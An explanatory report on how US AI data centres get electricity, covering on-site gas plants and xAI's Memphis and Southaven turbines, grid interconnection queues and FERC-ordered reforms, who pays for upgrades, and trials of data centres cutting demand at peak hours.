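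The American grid is available 99.93% of the time on average, or all but six hours a year. Some isolated plants are designed for a target of only 99%, which allows 88 hours of interruption a year. Buyers seem increasingly willing to accept this lower reliability.

### Why most of the ordered plants are not running

SemiAnalysis counted 75 GW of firm orders for on-site AI power in September 2026. It expected only about 3 GW of American data centre capacity to be running on on-site power by the end of the year.

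The orders are measured in generator capacity, while the 3 GW is IT power. If other sites need as many spare generators as OpenAI's, 75 GW of equipment would support around 50 GW of IT power, which is still nearly 17 times the 3 GW. Much of this gap is due to delivery times. Customers placed about 20 GW of the orders in the second quarter of 2026 alone, and an engine ordered then would typically arrive between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

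Some of the equipment will also end up without a site. The 75 GW excludes projects that have only been announced, but a buyer who has committed to pay for a generator may still lack a permit or gas. Turbines from failed projects are already reaching the resale market. Holbrook and colleagues expect the total in operation to at least double every year for several years. If it exactly doubled each year, it would reach 48 GW of IT power at the end of 2030, so most of today's orders could be running by then. It would take longer if permits and pipelines were as slow as Project Jupiter's.

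Fowlie cites a separate count from Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects. It puts the off-grid generation now powering American data centres at about 2 GW, with another 90 GW planned or announced. By both counts, on-site power is still small, and it would have to grow very quickly to supply half of the 100 GW that Ostrovsky thinks American AI could need by 2030.

### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

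On-site gas let xAI open its first Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, within 122 days in 2024. The company rented 16 MW turbines that fit on ordinary trucks, along with truck-mounted engines from VoltaGrid. Grid power came later, and WPLN, a public radio station in Nashville, reports that the site now runs on about a dozen turbines and some 300 MW from the regional utility.

xAI didn't apply for permits until January 2025, months after the turbines had started, and then for only 15 turbines. That April, an aircraft hired by the Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposes the project, took thermal images showing heat from 33 of 35 turbines, according to DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows*.

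xAI put the Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis and its power plant just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Mississippi allows "temporary" turbines to run for up to 12 months without an air permit. By early 2026 xAI had installed 27 of them there, with a capacity of 495 MW, according to a legal notice published by Earthjustice, an environmental law group representing opponents of the plant. In March the state approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant with 41 turbines. WPLN has since counted 59 turbines with a capacity of 1.4 GW.

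The civil rights organisation NAACP sued xAI in April 2026 for running the 27 turbines without federal permits. The US Justice Department tried to have the case dismissed, but the judge, Debra Brown, refused on 19 October, according to Jones's *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims* (2026). On 30 October she also refused xAI's own request to dismiss it. She found that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air rules, Bot Mutiny reports in *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). She has not yet ruled on whether xAI broke the law.

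The "temporary" label allowed the turbines to run without the usual controls. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) estimates from satellite readings that those without catalytic filters emitted about 0.93 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour, roughly nine times the rate in the permit calculation above. At that rate, two of xAI's turbines running all year would exceed the 250-ton limit. All 27 would emit about 4,400 tons, in line with the alleged total of over 5,000 tons reported in Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*.

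Estimates of how much this polluted the air around the first Colossus differ. University of Tennessee researchers working for TIME found from satellite data that average nitrogen dioxide had risen by 3% and peak levels right around the site by 79%. University of Memphis researchers calculated that the turbines would raise fine particles in two nearby neighbourhoods by only about 1% and leave nitrogen dioxide well below national limits, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens*. These findings are compatible, since a plume can cause high peaks nearby without raising the average much. However, the Memphis calculation relied on emissions reported by the company, and particles in the area already exceeded the national limit.

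The evidence of harm is stronger for the much larger plant at Southaven. According to *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (2026), two satellites recorded a rise of about 50% in local nitrogen dioxide as the turbine fleet grew. It was the most unusual increase among 656 US urban locations since 2020. About 116,000 people live in the hotspot. Most are Black, and two-thirds live in Tennessee, whose officials had no say over the Mississippi permit. Satellites measure all the gas between the ground and space, so the readings don't show exactly what residents breathe, and the hotspot has no official nitrogen dioxide monitor to measure that.

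The harm could be serious for residents and still cost xAI very little. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *New study finds proposed xAI gas plant could worsen regional air pollution* (2026) gives a modelled estimate that the permanent plant would cause tens of millions of dollars in health damage a year. Even a charge of $100 million a year would be only 1% of the $10 billion that a gigawatt of AI computing might earn annually. In New Jersey, regulators fined the data centre company DataOne $1.1 million in a case over 62 gas generators, about what a 1 GW data centre earning $10 billion a year makes in an hour. Fowlie concludes that charges based on pollution damage will be too weak to change decisions while companies value speed so highly. A slow permit process can change them because it removes the time advantage of burning gas on site. Project Jupiter's developer gave up its turbines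 after New Mexico's officials decided to hold a hearing.

### What a cleaner source has to beat

Cost estimates suggest that solar panels with batteries should often cost less than small gas plants, yet Fowlie notes that nearly all the off-grid capacity now being built burns gas, even in sunny West Texas. She guesses that gas is faster to install, and a company can also move its turbines to the next site. Power from a cleaner source at $100 per MWh is cheaper than what Meta reportedly pays in Ohio, but if that source arrives two years later than a gas plant would have, the lost revenue far exceeds the savings.

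On-site gas power takes longer to install than it did in 2024. Few builders can still rent a fleet of turbines within weeks, and new engines ordered today may take 15 to 24 months to arrive. Builders also need a permit and a pipeline. A cleaner source that could deliver firm power within two years would be competitive at many sites. Fuel cells have already won some orders partly on speed. The cloud company Nebius replaced the gas-burning generators planned for its first American on-site plant with 328 MW of fuel cells, citing faster deployment and easier permits.

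## Connecting data centres to the grid faster

A faster grid connection would remove much of the reason to burn gas on site. American grid operators are trying to shorten the studies that come before a connection, and the largest hopes to cut its studies from two years to one. Shorter studies would help most where the grid already has spare lines and power plants. Elsewhere, data centres would still wait for new plants and transformers, which often take three years or more.

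### From application to connection

Electricity travelling from a power plant to a customer divides among all the lines between them, and the paths that impede it least carry the most. A new plant or data centre can therefore overload a line many miles away, so the grid operator studies its effect on the whole network before connecting it.

The developer applies, pays a deposit and usually has to show it has land to build on. In the impact study, engineers add the project to a computer model of the grid at peak demand and look for lines and transformers it would overload. They estimate the cost of upgrading these, and the developer decides whether to continue. Almost 40% of the withdrawals between 2020 and 2023 came at this point, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026), a magazine article that argues for changing the process. Developers who continue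 get a second estimate, for the link between their site and the grid. If they accept it, they sign an interconnection agreement and the utility starts building.

Upgrade costs depend on who else is connecting, so one project's withdrawal can raise another's costs. Suppose a line can carry 1,000 MW and already carries 900 MW at peak. Project A would send another 150 MW over it, so A has to pay $60 million for a bigger line. Project B, next in the queue, would send 120 MW over the same line but owes nothing, because the engineers' model now includes A's upgrade. If A then withdraws, B alone would push the load to 1,020 MW. The engineers have to study B again, and B now owes the $60 million. Works in Progress reported an extreme case in which a restudy raised a 242 MW wind farm's upgrade costs from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm had started operating.

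### The queue for power plants

An interconnection queue is the list of projects waiting for a grid operator to study and approve their connection. Power plants and large users wait separately. Both waits can delay a data centre, because the plants that would supply it may also be waiting for approval.

The median power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. Agreements signed in 2023 took a median of 34 months to reach, so studies and negotiations seem to account for more of the wait than construction does. Developers have withdrawn 72% of the connection requests made since 2000. Some were speculative, and others were duplicates from developers who applied in several places to find the cheapest connection.

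More recent figures from PJM, the largest American grid operator, suggest that studies are no longer the main obstacle there. PJM's region stretches from Chicago to New Jersey and North Carolina. According to *US Grid Constraints*, another SemiAnalysis report (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), about 57 GW of plants in the region had passed their studies and signed or been offered an agreement by June 2026. But since 2020 developers had cancelled about 24 GW of projects after signing, largely because they could not get permits, equipment or finance.

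### The queue for large users

PJM has no queue for large users, according to an account of its yearly demand forecast (PJM, 2026). A data centre applies to the local utility, which studies the request under its own rules and reports the expected demand to PJM. Twelve utilities presented such requests in September 2026. For demand expected in the next few years, PJM now looks for a firm commitment, such as a construction contract. Utilities must also ask customers whether they have applied elsewhere.

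PJM has no common queue for data centres, so it has no withdrawal rate for them to compare with the 72% for power plants. But large users' requests are probably inflated too. In October 2025, data centres in Texas were seeking 143.5 GW of connections, though the state's main grid had never supplied more than 85.9 GW to all its customers at once.

Waits for large users are also hard to measure, because the promised dates change. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe utilities that agree to supply 500 MW in 2027 and later postpone the date to 2029, often without paying a penalty. They find that grid connections are now routinely delayed towards 2030, while developers of on-site power plants mostly aim for 2027 or 2028.

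Some of the extra study is necessary, because the local utility, AES Ohio, expects new demand to nearly triple its peak by 2032, and because data centres can leave the grid suddenly. On 22 July 2026, a routine disturbance on the transmission system caused data centres in PJM's region to switch nearly 3.9 GW of demand to their own generators. This was the largest such switch in PJM's history, according to PJM (2026), and affected voltage and frequency across the eastern grid. PJM has proposed rules that would make data centres stay connected through such disturbances.

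### Is the United States short of connections or of power plants?

Works in Progress argues that "America has the electricity to power its data centers" and lacks only a way to deliver it. Its best evidence is that the grid's owners built it for the few hours a year when demand is very high. In 2024, 42% of the capacity on Texas's main grid sat unused half the time. Developers also want to build more power plants. In every American grid region, the plants waiting for a connection have more total capacity than the region's peak demand.

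Neither fact shows that there is enough power when demand peaks. A plant that is idle on a mild night in April may already be fully used on the hottest evening in August. And a plant still waiting for a grid connection doesn't generate anything, so a shortage of connections for power plants reduces the generation available to data centres.

SemiAnalysis measures the capacity left over when supply is tightest:

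$$\text{headroom} = \text{accredited supply} - \text{peak demand} - \text{required reserves}$$

Accredited supply is the part of plants' maximum output that grid operators count on in those hours. For solar panels and batteries, it can be a small fraction of the maximum. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues calculate that American headroom is close to zero and will be negative by 2027. They expect the country to add barely 15 GW of accredited supply a year at first, for all customers, but about 21 GW of data centres in 2026.

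Negative headroom means that reserves are below the planners' target, not that blackouts are certain. The estimate is also less precise than it looks. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues acknowledge that utilities often struggle to work out their own headroom, and that clever developers still find capacity others have overlooked. Data centres also tend to use much less than the grid capacity they request, about half in the Berkeley study.

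PJM's shortfall figure comes from an auction rather than a model of the whole country. In the auction, PJM pays power plants in advance to be available in a particular year. For the year that begins in June 2027, it secured 134,478 MW of accredited capacity, which is 6,517 MW, or less than 5%, below its target. This leaves a reserve of 14.4% instead of 20%, so the risk of a shortage is higher than PJM's standard of one shortage in ten years.

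The auction compares plants' commitments with forecast demand, much of which will come from data centres that don't exist yet. PJM has forecast that its peak demand will grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with 30 GW of that coming from data centres. If developers finish these data centres late, the shortfall will be smaller.

Still, PJM is short of firm power, and connections explain only part of the shortage. The 24 GW of plants that developers cancelled after signing agreements to connect included 13.5 GW of gas plants, which would have covered the whole shortfall even if PJM had counted only half their capacity. Texas may face a similar problem, since Works in Progress itself cites a forecast that the state will be short of power in summer 2028.

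In most hours of the year, the real shortage is of grid connections. In the few hours of highest demand, large parts of the country are also running short of power plants. Faster connections would therefore be most useful for data centres that can use less power in those hours and for power plants that can supply more.

### Faster studies and fast lanes

Most large grid operators now study proposed power plants in groups. They model all the projects in a group together and divide the cost of an upgrade among those that need it. A withdrawal then changes the result less than if the operator studied projects one by one. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states, says in its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) that PJM studies each group in three phases and lets developers leave after each.

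Group studies haven't stopped the backlog from growing. PJM next plans to study power plants and large users together, under a plan called Fast Energization. PJM (2026) expects this to take one year instead of two. A data centre and a new plant that are close together may need fewer grid upgrades than either would alone, because less of the power has to cross the rest of the grid. Developers would get an early estimate of their costs and then have to commit money sooner, which should drive out speculative projects.

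Some large electricity customers doubt the plan. In *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, Miller (2026) argues on behalf of the Corporate Energy Buyers Association that it would delay both new power plants and new customers. That could happen if power plants withdrew and PJM had to restudy the data centres in the same group.

Even if the plan works, it will not add much power before 2030. Suppose a gas plant enters a one-year study in mid-2027 and signs an agreement in mid-2028. If its owner orders a turbine only then and waits three years for it, the plant can't open before mid-2031. An owner willing to take the risk of ordering the turbine when the study starts could save a year.

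Works in Progress proposes going further by auctioning places in a fast lane. Operators would study small groups of projects ahead of the rest, and developers would bid to join these groups. A developer knows things that officials don't, such as whether the neighbours are likely to object or a rare bird nests on the site. Its bid would reflect that knowledge, which the scoring systems in operators' existing fast lanes can't capture.

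Such schemes may add little capacity at first. PJM's own fast lane accepts up to ten requests a year from large plants, according to a July report by PJM (2026). If all ten succeeded and each supplied 500 MW of accredited capacity, they would add 5 GW, less than the shortfall in a single auction. Auctioning *data centre* connections might also speed up AI as a whole but leave smaller companies at the back of the queue, since Amazon can outbid almost any start-up.

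Some plants can avoid most of the wait by using an existing connection. PJM lets a new plant take over the connection rights of a closing plant, and lets owners add equipment that shares a connection an existing plant doesn't fully use. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in much of the Great Plains, has a separate, faster study for plants that serve one large user no more than two substations away. MISO, another large operator in the middle of the country, planned a similar option for plants that are next to a large user and send no power to the wider grid, according to Climate Solutions Law (2026).

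### Connecting before the upgrades are finished

Texas lets new power plants connect before the utility has finished upgrading the grid if they agree to reduce their output when lines are full. Works in Progress gives this policy, known as "connect and manage", much of the credit for Texas having the country's fastest-moving interconnection queue. Developers elsewhere can ask for similar terms, but 87% of the capacity in interconnection requests is for full service. Grid operators such as PJM pay plants to be available when demand peaks, but a plant without full service can't earn these payments.

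That is a limitation for data centres, because a plant that may have to switch off when the grid is strained supplies cheap energy for most of the year but no firm power. Connecting thousands of megawatts this way would lower PJM's electricity prices but would not reduce its capacity shortfall.

Operators can make the same bargain with large users. Since June 2026, SPP has been able to offer them an interruptible service for up to seven years, until there are enough lines and plants to supply them at all times. FERC has also ordered PJM to offer an interim service to data centres that share a connection with a power plant. The data centre still needs a substation and a line to it, but it doesn't have to wait for every upgrade farther away. How many gigawatts this adds will depend on how much demand data centres are willing to cut at peaks.

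### More power through the same lines

Heat limits how much power many transmission lines can carry. The current warms the wire, which expands and sags towards the ground. Utilities have traditionally set the limit for a hot day with little wind, and it stays the same when the weather is better. If they measure or forecast the conditions along the line, they can raise the limit whenever the air carries away more heat. Because heating rises with the square of the current, the gain is:

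$$\frac{I_{\text{new}}}{I_{\text{old}}} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{cooling}_{\text{new}}}{\text{cooling}_{\text{old}}}}$$

Here *I* is the highest safe current. A wind that removes 44% more heat lets the line carry 20% more power. But the gain is smallest on hot, still days, when air conditioners are running and the grid most needs the extra capacity.

New wires on existing towers don't have that weakness. Some modern wires have cores that expand very little, so they can run much hotter without sagging too far. When the air is at 35°C, an old wire with a 75°C limit can be 40 degrees hotter than the air, while a new one with a 155°C limit can be 120 degrees hotter. At those limits, the new wire sheds about three times as much heat and can carry roughly one and a half times the current, after allowing for the higher resistance of hot metal.

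Both methods often take only one to three years, according to FERC, which took the figure from groups that promote the technology. How many gigawatts they add depends on the line and the equipment connected to it. Once a line can carry more, the transformer at its end may become the new limit, and on very long lines voltage rather than heat often sets the limit. FERC wants PJM to consider such methods in every study for a large user and to explain any decision to build something slower instead, but it isn't requiring PJM to use them.

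New long-distance lines can add far more, by bringing power from regions that have some to spare. Operators already run expensive plants near cities because the lines from cheaper ones are full. Works in Progress puts the extra cost of this congestion and similar inefficiencies at $11.5 billion in 2023, 45% more than the year before. But a line across several states needs permits and land along its whole route, and commonly takes most of a decade. A line proposed today will probably do little for AI before the mid-2030s.

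A transmission line between regions also needs surplus power at the other end. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, expects 13 of the 23 areas it assesses to face shortages in the next decade. Demand peaks at different times in regions with different weather, so two regions with shortages can still help each other, though less than a region with spare plants could.

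### Waiting for transformers and breakers

A finished study is of little use if the utility can't get the equipment. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that the transformers that connect power plants to the grid take three to four years to arrive, up from about 18 months. Horton put the wait for high-voltage transformers at five years or more. High-voltage breakers, the switches that disconnect a faulty line before it damages anything else, are scarce too. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues give these shortages as the main reason the utilities' dates are slipping.

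Transformer lead times limit how much time faster studies can save. If a utility orders a transformer that takes three years to arrive only when the study ends, a two-year study means a five-year wait for a connection. Cutting the study to 90 days reduces the wait to three and a quarter years. That is a large saving, but the wait is still longer than it takes to build a data centre.

Utilities could save more time by ordering transformers before they know which projects will go ahead, but someone would have to accept the risk of paying for equipment that nobody uses. AI companies have more to gain from an early connection than utilities do, and some already provide large financial guarantees. The data centre company Switch, for example, arranged a multi-billion-dollar credit facility in 2026 to back its commitments to power suppliers, though a start-up would struggle to do the same.

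### The reforms in December 2026

In October 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, directed FERC to consider standard rules for connecting large users. In June 2026 FERC ordered each regional operator under its authority to justify its existing rules or propose better ones, rather than issuing the national rule many people had expected. A summary by the law firm Willkie, *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026), predicted that the order would have little immediate effect.

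FERC's order to PJM suggests that studies for new users of 50 MW or more should take no longer than 60 to 90 days. It also suggests requiring larger financial commitments at each stage to discourage speculative requests. SPP's fee of $10,000 and initial deposit of $100,000 would do little to deter a company planning to spend billions.

Five operators filed their proposals in November, according to Patel (2026), in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*. PJM concentrated on faster studies. Others gave more attention to flexible demand, to rules for users that bring their own power plants, and to making costs visible, as Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, reported. The main changes had reached different stages by early December:

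| Operator | Change | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| PJM | One-year joint study of plants and large users | Filed 16 November 2026; PJM wants a decision within 120 days |
| PJM | Fast lane for up to ten large plants a year | FERC approved it in June 2026 |
| PJM | Power cuts for large users without matching new generation | FERC rejected most of the plan on 9 October 2026 |
| SPP | Special study process for large users, about 90 days | FERC approved it in January 2026 |
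| SPP | Interruptible service for up to seven years | FERC approved it in June 2026 |
| ERCOT (Texas) | "Batch Zero" process for large users | ERCOT proposed rules in March 2026 |

The October rejection shows why a quick national solution is difficult. PJM had wanted to cut supply to large users that did not bring enough new generation. FERC objected that the plan intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). FERC regulates transmission between states, while the states regulate sales to final customers, and a data centre's connection involves both. FERC commissioner David LaCerte has said the agency will dictate solutions if the operators fail to fix the problems it has identified (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*).

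Most of Texas is on its own grid, which is largely outside FERC's authority. The grid's operator, ERCOT, designed Batch Zero to study large users together instead of one at a time. The proposed rules would make applicants disclose similar requests elsewhere, which matters in a state with 143.5 GW of requests. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the process to encourage sites that combine their own generators with some access to the grid.

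PJM's proposal is the most important one still undecided. A decision within 120 days would come by mid-March 2027, and the first group of projects would then need another year of study.

### Who pays for the upgrades

In PJM's region, a new power plant pays for all the grid upgrades that would not have been necessary without it. A new data centre often doesn't. The local utility usually adds the cost of the upgrades to the transmission charges that all customers in its area pay. Each customer's share depends on how much it uses when demand peaks, so the charge per gigawatt is roughly:

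$$\text{charge} = \frac{R + U}{D + L}$$

*R* is the yearly cost of the existing grid, *U* is the yearly cost of the upgrades, *D* is the existing peak demand and *L* is the data centre's demand. Suppose the existing grid costs $1 billion a year and serves a peak of 10 GW, so the charge is $100 million per gigawatt. A 1 GW data centre then connects. If its upgrades cost $200 million a year, the charge rises to $109 million, and the existing customers together pay $91 million a year more. If the upgrades cost $50 million, the charge falls to about $95 million and the existing customers save $45 million.

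So a data centre can raise or lower other people's bills, depending on whether its upgrades cost more or less per gigawatt than the existing grid. The worst outcome for households is an expensive upgrade for a data centre that never opens. In the first example, households and other existing customers would then pay the whole $200 million.

FERC wants to prevent this. In June it ordered operators to show that they can stop utilities and AI companies from shifting huge costs onto ordinary customers (Tamborrino and Kirkland, 2026, *FERC acts to force US markets to protect electricity ratepayers*). Large users would sign agreements to pay a minimum amount towards the utility's costs, according to the law firm White & Case. PJM's new study process would also identify which upgrades data centres had caused, so that states could bill the data centres for them.

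Data centres can afford to pay for the transmission investment they cause. Buckeye, which commented on the federal proposals, said that about 10 GW of new demand around Dominion's network in Virginia, mostly from data centres, had led to about $12 billion of investment in transmission, or $1.2 billion per gigawatt. At the capital recovery factor that Epoch AI uses for buildings, $1.2 billion comes to about $160 million a year, less than 2% of the yearly cost of Epoch AI's model data centre. Charging data centres the full amount would protect other customers and probably stop very few projects.

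The cost of securing enough power plants is a bigger problem and harder to solve. Works in Progress reports that electricity suppliers paid $14.7 billion in PJM's 2025 auction, up from $2.2 billion a year earlier. PJM's region has about 67 million people, so the increase was nearly $190 per person, although businesses pay much of it. When power plants are scarce, the auction price rises for everyone, including households whose demand hasn't changed. A data centre that pays for its own wires still contributes to that increase.

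Data centres weren't the only cause. In early 2024 FERC approved a stricter way of counting how much each plant contributes when supply is tight, which probably made capacity look scarcer in the auctions that followed. Slow connections contributed too. According to Works in Progress, the 2025 auction would have cost 63% less if PJM had connected 30% of the renewable projects that had been waiting for five years or more. That assumes developers would have built them, but they might not have, given the 24 GW of projects cancelled after signing.

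Household bills also include many costs unrelated to AI. In one typical utility area in Texas, regulated charges, which pay for power lines among other things, grew from 28% of the average household bill in 2002 to 40% in 2025. Much of that period came before the AI boom, so data centres alone can't explain the rise in bills.

Officials have tried to limit what households pay. In April 2026 FERC let PJM keep a cap and a floor on auction prices for two more years. The cap protects customers from another sudden jump in prices, but it also limits what a new power plant can earn. To attract new plants, the White House and the governors of PJM's 13 states had asked in January for a special auction with prices guaranteed for 15 years. They wanted PJM to bill the cost to suppliers of new data centres that had not secured their own new capacity or agreed to cut their demand.

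## Data centres that cut or move their demand

A data centre that draws less power in the grid's busiest hours adds little to peak demand, so it can often connect without waiting for new plants or lines. Researchers at Duke University calculated in 2025 that American grids could supply 76 GW of new load if the new users cut their yearly energy use by 0.25%. That is three-quarters of what Ostrovsky thinks American AI could need by 2030. But later modelling suggests that many of these users would have to leave the grid almost completely for a few hours a year. In trials, slowing or pausing the computing has cut power by only 10% to 40%, so batteries or generators would have to cover the rest.

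### The Duke study

Utilities build for the few busiest hours of the year, so much of the grid is usually idle. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025) found that average demand was 53% of peak demand in the regions it covered. A data centre that always draws 1 GW raises the peak by 1 GW, and planners have to find more firm power to match. If it stops drawing from the grid whenever demand nears the peak, existing plants can supply it for the rest of the year by burning more fuel, and no new plant has to be built.

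To estimate how much flexible load would fit, Norris and colleagues took hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 balancing authorities, the organisations that keep supply and demand equal in their areas. These areas account for 95% of peak demand in the continental United States. The researchers assumed that each grid could serve its highest summer and winter demand of those nine years, but no more. They then added a constant new load to every hour and counted any excess as a cut:

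$$\text{cut}_h = \max(0,\ D_h + L - P)$$

Here *D<sub>h</sub>* is existing demand in hour *h*, *L* is the new load and *P* is the seasonal peak. Suppose the peak is 100 GW and the new load is 5 GW. When existing demand is 94 GW, the new load can run at full power. At 97 GW, it has to drop by 2 GW, or 40%. The researchers added up the cuts for each year, divided each total by the energy the new load would have used that year without cuts, and averaged the results over the nine years. They raised *L* until this average reached a chosen limit.

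| Energy given up | New load that fits | Equivalent hours at full power | Hours with any cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 22 | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 44 | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 88 | 366 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 438 | 1,848 | 4.5 hours |

Most of the cuts are partial. They are spread over 85 hours a year and average about a quarter of the new users' power. In 88% of those hours, the users keep at least half of their power. The cuts add up to 0.25% of the 8,760 hours in a year, which people often quote as 22 hours of disconnection.

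Norris and colleagues call this a first estimate and say that the country still needs new plants and lines. They left out transmission, so a data centre could stay within its region's limit and still overload the line to its own substation. They also ignored how quickly power plants can start or change output. But grids keep reserves above their past peaks, so some could serve more demand than the study assumes. This applies less in PJM's region, where the latest auctions left reserves below target.

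Local grid limits can greatly change how much a data centre must cut. Slides by encoord (2026), a company that models power grids, include a case in which a 600 MW load would have to cut up to 80 MW when every line is working. The largest cut rises to 250 MW if the grid must also withstand the sudden loss of a line or other major component, as planners normally require.

### How deep the cuts would be

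The cut needed in the worst hour can be much deeper than the average. Under the Duke formula, new users have to cut all their demand when existing demand reaches the old record, because no capacity is left for them.

*Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom* (Johnson, Blanford and Bistline, 2026) uses a model of 16 American regions. For every hour of a year, the model calculates which plants run, when batteries discharge and how much power flows between regions. The study kept the plants and batteries of 2024 and placed the new load wherever it would need the fewest cuts. The first 10 GW needed no cuts, mainly because existing batteries could discharge at more useful times. At 50 GW, the new users gave up less than 0.1% of their energy, in no more than 20 hours a year, but in 14 of the 16 regions they had to cut over 90% of their demand in at least one hour.

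Emerald AI, Google, Nvidia and others launched the AI Energy Management Alliance in September 2026. The alliance says flexible operation could make room for about 100 GW. Johnson and colleagues consider about 50 GW more realistic. In their model, making room for 100 GW means data centres would have to cut their demand in an average of 146 hours a year, and in the worst region one cut would last 43 hours.

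Developers also aren't building where the grid has spare capacity. EPRI expects 49 GW of new data centre demand between 2024 and 2030. Based on announced projects, about 13 GW of that would be in the South Atlantic region, which includes Virginia, whereas the model would put less than 4 GW there. Without new power plants, data centres in the region would have to cut their demand during more than 550 hours a year.

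Johnson and colleagues describe their results as upper bounds because the model uses one year's weather and leaves out transmission limits within regions. However, they also assume that no region had spare capacity in 2024, which lowers their estimates. Both this study and the Duke study still find that the grid could take tens of gigawatts of new demand in most hours of the year, but they differ in how much they show about the remaining hours.

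### Ways to cut

Training is the easiest work to interrupt. A training program regularly saves a copy of the model's current state, called a checkpoint, so an operator can pause the run and resume it later from the last checkpoint.

An operator can also slow the chips down. The power a chip uses for computing rises with its clock speed and with the square of its voltage, and a slower chip can run at a lower voltage. Lowering both by 10% cuts this power by about 27%. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) found that AI jobs lost little speed under mild power caps but much more under tight ones, which limits the saving.

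Data centres usually can't delay answering users' requests, known as inference, but they can send the work to another site. *Shift or curtail?* (Khanal, Roh and colleagues, 2026) reports that during a winter peak in Virginia, researchers sent part of an inference workload to Illinois with almost no change in response times. The requests came from software that imitates users (*Power-Flexible AI Data Centers*, 2026), so the trial didn't put real customers' requests at risk. The second site needs spare chips, which few companies have.

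Simulations suggest that most of the flexibility comes from training. In *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Power Grids and AI Data Centers* (2026), training provided 84% of the power cut. *Grid Integration of Gigawatt-Scale AI Data Centers under Connect-and-Manage* (2026) simulates a week at a site with several kinds of work. At peak demand, the control software slowed low-priority training to between 5% and 20% of full speed, while the most important training completed 98% of its planned work over the week. A site that mostly runs models for users, which is called inference, would have much less demand to cut. Such sites could become the usual case, since Norris and colleagues cite an EPRI estimate that inference uses about 60% of a model's energy and training 30%.

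Batteries and generators let a data centre keep its chips running while it takes nothing from the grid. Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* puts the cost of large batteries that can supply power for four hours at $1,300 per kilowatt. A data centre with 1 GW of IT power draws about 1.4 GW at full load, so enough batteries to cover it would cost $1.8 billion, well under the $5 billion for an on-site gas plant that runs all year. If the data centre earns $10 billion a year and already has its chips, the batteries pay for themselves if they let it open just over two months earlier.

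Four-hour batteries won't always be enough. In Johnson and colleagues' model, the longest cut at 50 GW lasted eight hours in the worst region. If the site also reduced its own demand by 30%, the batteries would last nearly six hours. A generator can run for as long as it has fuel, but regulators restrict the use of emergency diesel generators because they pollute. New gas generators would cost more and need the same scarce equipment as full-time plants. Some sites have them anyway. In October 2025, Epoch AI reported that xAI's first Colossus was using grid power off-peak and its own generation at peak times.

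### What the trials achieved

The first field trial of a software-only method for cutting a data centre's power use took place in Phoenix in May 2025, on 256 Nvidia chips in an Oracle data centre. Ten of the fifteen researchers who reported the trial work for Emerald AI, whose software controlled the chips. The researchers labelled each job with the slowdown its user would accept over three to six hours: none, 10%, 25% or 50%. On two days, the software cut power use by 25% for three hours while local demand was at its peak. In 33 experiments with 212 jobs, no job slowed by more than its label allowed.

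That success depends on the labels, which the researchers chose with advice from industry partners. In the strictest of the four mixes of work, 44% of the chips ran jobs that the software could not slow. Real customers might tolerate less slowing than the labels allowed. The trial also measured the chips' power rather than the whole building's. Epoch AI's figures put chips at about 41% of a site's demand, so a 25% cut in their power alone would reduce the site's demand by about 10%. The actual cut would be somewhat larger, because the servers and cooling would use less power too.

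A London trial in December 2025 measured whole racks and tested faster responses. *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (2026), by Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius, describes a cluster of 96 newer Nvidia chips drawing 130 kilowatts. EPRI and National Grid, which owns the high-voltage lines in England and Wales, sent 22 requests over five days, some without warning. The cluster cut its power by 30% within 40 seconds in one test and by 40% in about a minute in another. It also held a 10% cut for more than ten hours, during which the highest-priority jobs ran at 98.8% of normal speed. The trial shows little about inference because the listed jobs were all fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to a particular use.

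Both trials were part of DCFlex, an EPRI programme that now has more than ten demonstration sites, according to EPRI's *Grid-integrated Flexible Data Centers* (2026). Emerald AI and its partners planned a flexible data centre of nearly 100 MW, called Aurora, in Virginia for 2026. It would be more than 700 times the size of the London cluster. Its operators would have to coordinate cooling and electrical equipment as well as chips.

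The trials show that software can make moderate cuts quickly and accurately, but not that a data centre can keep working after cutting its demand by 90%, as most regions would need in the worst hours. To cut that much, a site would need its own power supply or its customers' permission to stop.

### Why owners resist, and what persuades them

A data centre earning $10 billion a year would lose about $25 million in revenue from 22 hours of complete shutdown. That is tiny compared with the cost of waiting a year for a connection. On these figures, switching off the chips would also be much cheaper than buying batteries for them, which would cost about $225 million a year, spread over 15 years at a 9% return.

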